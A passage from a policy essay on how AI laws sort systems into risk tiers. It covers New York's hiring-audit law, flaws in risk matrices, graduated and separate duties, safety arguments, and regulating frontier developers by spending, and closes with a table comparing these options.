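The data do not establish whether the other 373 were breaking the law. Some of them may not have used automated tools. Others may have judged that their tools did not substantially assist a decision, and the law does not require them to publish that judgment or their reasons for it. A few may have posted an audit that the students failed to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the absence of an audit means that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply to it.

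The audits were supposed to show the public whether hiring tools treated groups differently. Whether the low number, 18 out of 391, reflects widespread violations or a very narrow law, job applicants learned almost nothing about most employers.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, covers the first two years of enforcement, during which the responsible city department received only two complaints. The department had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. They also called the city's information line to test how it handled complaints about these tools, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

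The department's count of one and the auditors' count of 17 are the nearest thing to a real test of whether two official readers of an AI law agree, and the agreement was poor. The auditors found only potential violations, because they could not tell from a website how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But the department was looking at the same websites, so its low count probably reflects how it looked more than how employers behaved.

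Waiting for complaints was never likely to work, because the applicants most likely to complain are those who know that software scored them. They mainly learn this from a notice, which employers outside the law or in breach of it don't send. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. A full year could therefore cost an employer more than $500,000, but the threat has little effect if the department doesn't find the employers to fine.

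The EU's database lists the companies that have claimed an exemption and the condition each one relies on, which New York's inspectors have no equivalent of. An authority could pick 50 entries at random, ask for the assessments and test the products without waiting for a complaint. It would still miss providers who decided that their products were not on the Annex III list at all, because the database would have no entry for them. Like the New York employers who posted nothing, these providers could be right, mistaken or evasive.

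## Alternatives to a single fixed tier

Better checking would catch more systems in the wrong tier, but even a correctly assigned tier can be misleading. Several proposals would therefore attach duties to AI systems without first assigning each one to a single tier.

### How categories can reverse the order of risks

A risk matrix is a grid that sorts hazards into a few bands of probability and a few of severity. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

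The simplest grid divides probability and severity into two bands each. Suppose that both run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5. A hazard gets a low rating if it is below the cut on both measures, a high rating if it is above the cut on both, and a medium rating otherwise. The expected loss is probability times severity.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
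| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.24 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.026 |

Hazard A has more than nine times the expected loss of hazard B, but B gets the higher rating.

Narrower bands make such errors smaller but do not remove them. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, because a higher probability makes up for a lower severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the cell borders cannot follow that curve because they are vertical and horizontal. A logarithmic scale straightens the curve but leaves it diagonal.

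The errors are worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose that probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability and severity of 0.375 each has an expected loss of 0.14 and gets a low rating. One with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.065 and gets a medium rating. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such conditions. AI may well fit this pattern, since chatbots often make trivial mistakes and would very rarely help anyone build a weapon.

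In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu checked whether a risk matrix would misrank the risks of infection from blood transfusions, using Canadian data. Severe infections were indeed rarer, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. However, the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. The matrix ranked a larger risk below a smaller one only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not let the matrices determine them.

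The AI Act doesn't use a risk matrix, although it also defines risk by probability and severity. The lesson for tiers in general is that they can separate very large risks from very small ones but are unreliable in between. Cox proved that a consistent matrix needs a middle category between the highest and the lowest. The Act, however, subjects a recruitment tool to either the full set of high-risk duties or very few.

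### Sudden jumps and clear rules

Law professor Adam Kolber has argued since 2014 that the law often turns gradual differences into sudden ones. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a better arrangement to a dimmer switch, where turning the knob a little changes the light a little. He calls such a relationship smooth, and calls it bumpy when a small change in the input sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes an enormous one.

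Mistakes in placing a cut-off are more serious under bumpy rules. If a legislator sets the cut-off slightly too low, a smooth rule gives slightly wrong results, but a bumpy rule can impose every duty on someone who should have had none. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that people often have to place a cut-off without knowing what it is for. American jurors may have to decide whether a driver's recklessness was "extreme", which separates murder from manslaughter, without knowing what sentence either verdict carries. Kolber suggests telling them, but that would not help with AI tiers, because providers who classify their own systems already know the consequences and have an interest in them.

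The usual defence of sharp lines is that they are easy to follow. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set in advance, from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", whose content is settled when someone applies them to a case. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to interpret and enforce, and people are less likely to comply with a law if finding out what it requires is expensive.

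Whether a detailed rule or a standard is better can depend on how many systems it will cover. Suppose the rule costs €5 million to write and €2,000 to apply to each system, while the standard costs €1 million to write and €20,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than about 220 systems (€4 million ÷ €18,000). There are probably far more recruitment systems than that, but there are fewer frontier models.

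This supports rules over case-by-case judgement, but it doesn't justify sudden jumps in what the rules require. Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as separate from how simple or complex a law should be. Under a published formula, obligations can change gradually and a company can still work them out in advance, as it can with a tax rate.

### Should the AI Act classify case by case?

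One legal criticism of the AI Act is that it is not truly risk-based, because Annex III decides in advance which uses are typically dangerous and nobody assesses the particular system. A tool that finds duplicate records can match a listed use merely because of where people use it, and its provider must then show that the Article 6(3) filter applies. Health software that doesn't qualify as a medical device can avoid the high-risk duties even if it affects patients. According to this criticism, legislators also had little evidence of actual harm when they chose the list, and they gave no separate weight to benefits. It would be better to judge each system on its own facts.

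EU law on medical devices already lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, so a neural network that nobody can fully explain might be acceptable if it finds more tumours. The AI Act is unclear on whether a provider may justify a risk this way.

The criticism identifies real errors in the list, but case-by-case classification would give providers more freedom to choose their own tier. A vendor that now has to argue about four conditions would instead argue about the overall balance of harm and benefit, and few authorities could check its answer. New York's hiring law is an example of what can happen when a company's duties depend on its own judgement of how much its software matters. It would be safer to keep the list and correct it with evidence. The Commission can already change both the list and the filter, so it could exempt a type of tool after studying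 how a sample of those tools performed.

### Duties that rise with the risk

Under a graduated scheme, a regulator publishes a formula that sets how extensive a provider's duties are based on some measure of risk, and the provider supplies the measurement. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post, argues for such formulas using the example of US sentences for cocaine. The mandatory minimum jumps from nothing to five years at 500 grams, and to ten years at five kilograms. More brackets would make the jumps smaller, but a hundred brackets would make the law long and opaque, and a single function could do the same job.

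Gradual duties would remove most of the incentive to stay just below a cut-off. The provider in the previous section's example faced €400,000 in duties as soon as it had more than 100 business customers. Suppose it instead owed €4,000 for each customer beyond the hundredth, up to the same maximum. With 112 customers, it would owe €48,000 out of €240,000 in extra profit, so it would have no reason to stop at 100. Hiding the extra customers would save it €48,000 instead of €400,000.

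Scaling works for duties that come in amounts, such as hours of testing or the number of audits a year. It doesn't work for a ban, an entry in a register or a lock on a company's servers, which can't usefully be applied in part. A scheme with such all-or-nothing duties will still have some cut-offs, though it can set them at different points.

A formula that scales duties smoothly also limits the damage from small measurement errors, but not from a proxy that is badly wrong. The distilled model described earlier used about a sixth of the AI Act's compute threshold. If testing rose in proportion to compute, the developer would do a sixth of the testing required at the threshold, even if the model was as capable as others that had reached it. Recruitment software has no obvious quantity to measure. Canada's questionnaire produces a score that could be used in a formula, but officials had to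 decide how many points each answer was worth.

The AI Act allows some gradation within the high-risk tier. Human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and accuracy must be "appropriate". The Commission could therefore issue guidelines that set lighter requirements for a short points formula than for a neural network. Providers would find this fairer but harder to budget for, because they can't calculate the cost of meeting an "appropriate" standard.

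Anthropic aims to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as risk increases. Companies would still argue about which step applied to them, but the argument would matter less if the steps were small.

### Separate triggers for separate duties

A high-risk label brings a whole package of duties. Regulators could instead attach each duty to the property that makes it necessary, and a system with several of these properties would be subject to all the corresponding duties. The provider would answer several narrow questions about its system rather than one broad one.

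| If the system ... | The provider must ... |
|---|---|
| Evaluates people | Test whether it treats groups differently |
| Talks to people | Tell them that it is a machine |
| Can move equipment | Analyse what happens when it fails |
| Keeps learning after release | Compare it regularly with the version it first assessed |

These four questions allow 16 combinations of duties without anyone having to define 16 tiers. A wrong answer also matters less, because a provider that wrongly denies that its software evaluates people would skip the bias test but still have to meet its other duties.

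The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, supports this kind of separation. Its comments to a Californian working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), point out that a policy against algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and companies from a policy against cyberattacks. The worry about burdening small firms is also stronger where many start-ups are putting AI into healthcare than where a few large companies are building frontier models. A single definition of "high-risk" would fit at least one of these policies badly.

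Separate triggers don't settle what each property means. It would still be unclear whether the CV summariser's summaries evaluate anyone, as it is under the AI Act, but only one duty would depend on the answer. Overlapping duties can also be confusing. A rejected job applicant in the EU may have one right to an explanation under the GDPR and another under the AI Act, each with different conditions.

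A more serious weakness is that some risks come from combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Together they could pose a danger that neither poses alone. A checklist applied to each model separately would miss this danger. The Commission's draft assesses chains of AI modules as a whole for much the same reason.

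### A written argument instead of a tier

A safety argument, or safety case, makes a claim about a particular system and supports it with smaller claims and evidence. For the robot cell, the main claim might be that the robot fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 10,000 people who enter. The manufacturer would have to show that the stop circuit has its own switch, and measure how often the circuit fails and how often the circuit and camera fail for the same reason. A reviewer can accept the argument, reject it or ask for more evidence.

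A safety argument handles straddling better than any label does, because it can cover a chain of modules, the tools a model has, and the way people use the system without anyone deciding which category they belong to. This approach requires expertise, since someone has to write the argument and someone else has to be able to find its flaws.

Anthropic's risk reports are the most prominent attempt to do this for frontier models. Its earlier system cards mostly described what a model could do and how the company had tested it. In the risk reports, the company also has to explain how someone could cause harm with the models, how its safeguards would prevent that, and how much risk remains. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

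The reports assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This extra check is sensible because ten companies could each proceed after showing that they add only a little risk, and the total could still be unacceptable.

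Replacing a tier with a report can also remove the requirements that came with the tier. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, its policy set a cautious default while the company gathered evidence. With a report, a company can conclude that the evidence is inconclusive and carry on. Under the old version of Anthropic's policy, once a model crossed the first threshold for AI research, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February rewrite instead recommends that the whole industry make a comparable "strong argument."

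Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. A safety argument would be a substitute for a tier only if someone outside the company could reject it and the system had to stay off the market until they accepted it.

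Giving officials that power creates the opposite problem when nobody knows what will satisfy them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A company in that position can't tell in advance whether its argument is good enough. Publishing criteria for a good argument would help, but it would gradually bring back some of the fixed lists that safety arguments are meant to replace.

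### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose sorting developers rather than models. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. California and New York already combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, but under the sample law spending alone would be enough.

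Their case rests partly on how fast models change. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI released o1-mini. This small model was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI itself, by contrast, is easy to recognise as a frontier developer from its budget, and its category doesn't change with each release.

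A company-level rule also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and add tools to models they already have, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to say how much change makes a model new. Under the proposal, the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or selling. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, whether it describes them as a release, an update or a new training method.

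The duties could cover problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages the company's monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They leave open how strict the duties should be. Their examples range from public disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

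One objection to a $1 billion spending threshold is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less than that. This seems manageable, because courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and a frontier laboratory would find the split hard to hide.

The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it. In the three-company example from the section on compute, the companies would together spend about $12 million on training, at $2 per chip-hour, to produce a model above the AI Act's threshold. That is a little over 1% of the trigger. Regulating large companies would still be worthwhile, since they are likely to produce the most capable models first, but it can't be the only defence.

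The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would still classify models. It wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition of frontier models that changes over time and depends on the capabilities relevant to each risk. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than a budget does, but the agency would face the same ambiguous tests that troubled Anthropic.

Lawfare describes another company-level design, which the US executive branch is considering. A self-regulatory organisation would write legally binding rules for all frontier developers, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the courts. The main criticisms are that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle development. The design would still need a cut-off for who counts as a frontier developer and has to join, although few companies would be near it.

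### Three systems under the four alternatives

The table applies the alternatives to the chained recruitment tool, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the robot cell with a learned detector. In it, "company-level regulation" means the $1 billion trigger.

| System | Alternative | What improves | Cost in predictability | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment chain | Gradual duties | Testing grows with the number of applicants and the software's influence on who gets an interview | Moderate, because the vendor must estimate that influence | Someone must decide which modules to count |
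| | Separate triggers | The ranker owes bias tests, while the scheduler owes almost nothing | Low for most modules, higher for the summariser | Errors build up between modules |
| | Safety argument | The vendor must account for the error rate of the whole chain | High, unless the regulator says what rate is acceptable | Small vendors may lack the skills to write one, and authorities the staff to check it |
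| | Company-level regulation | Nothing for most vendors, which spend far too little | None | Applicants need protection from some other law |
| Model just under the compute cut-off | Gradual duties | It owes nearly the same as a model just above | Low, if the formula is public | Compute can badly understate what the model can do |
| | Separate triggers | Hacking ability or public weights can each bring their own duty | Moderate, because test results may be unclear | Abilities that nobody tests for, and dangerous combinations of models |
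| | Safety argument | It can take account of distillation, tools and longer reasoning | High | Nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough |
| | Company-level regulation | A large developer owes duties whatever the compute figure | Very low | Capable models from small developers |
| Robot cell | Gradual duties | Little, since integrity levels already rise with the risk | Low | Proving that the detector is reliable enough for the strictest levels |
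| | Separate triggers | The detector owes checks on its training data, and the stop circuit owes a failure analysis | Low | Failures that the two parts share |
| | Safety argument | It can reflect the wiring, which changed the risk 300-fold in the earlier example | Moderate, though safety engineers already work with numerical targets | The argument may overlook rare cases, such as the technician under the conveyor |
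| | Company-level regulation | Nothing, because the maker's research budget says little about whether the robot will stop | None | The cell still needs product-safety rules |
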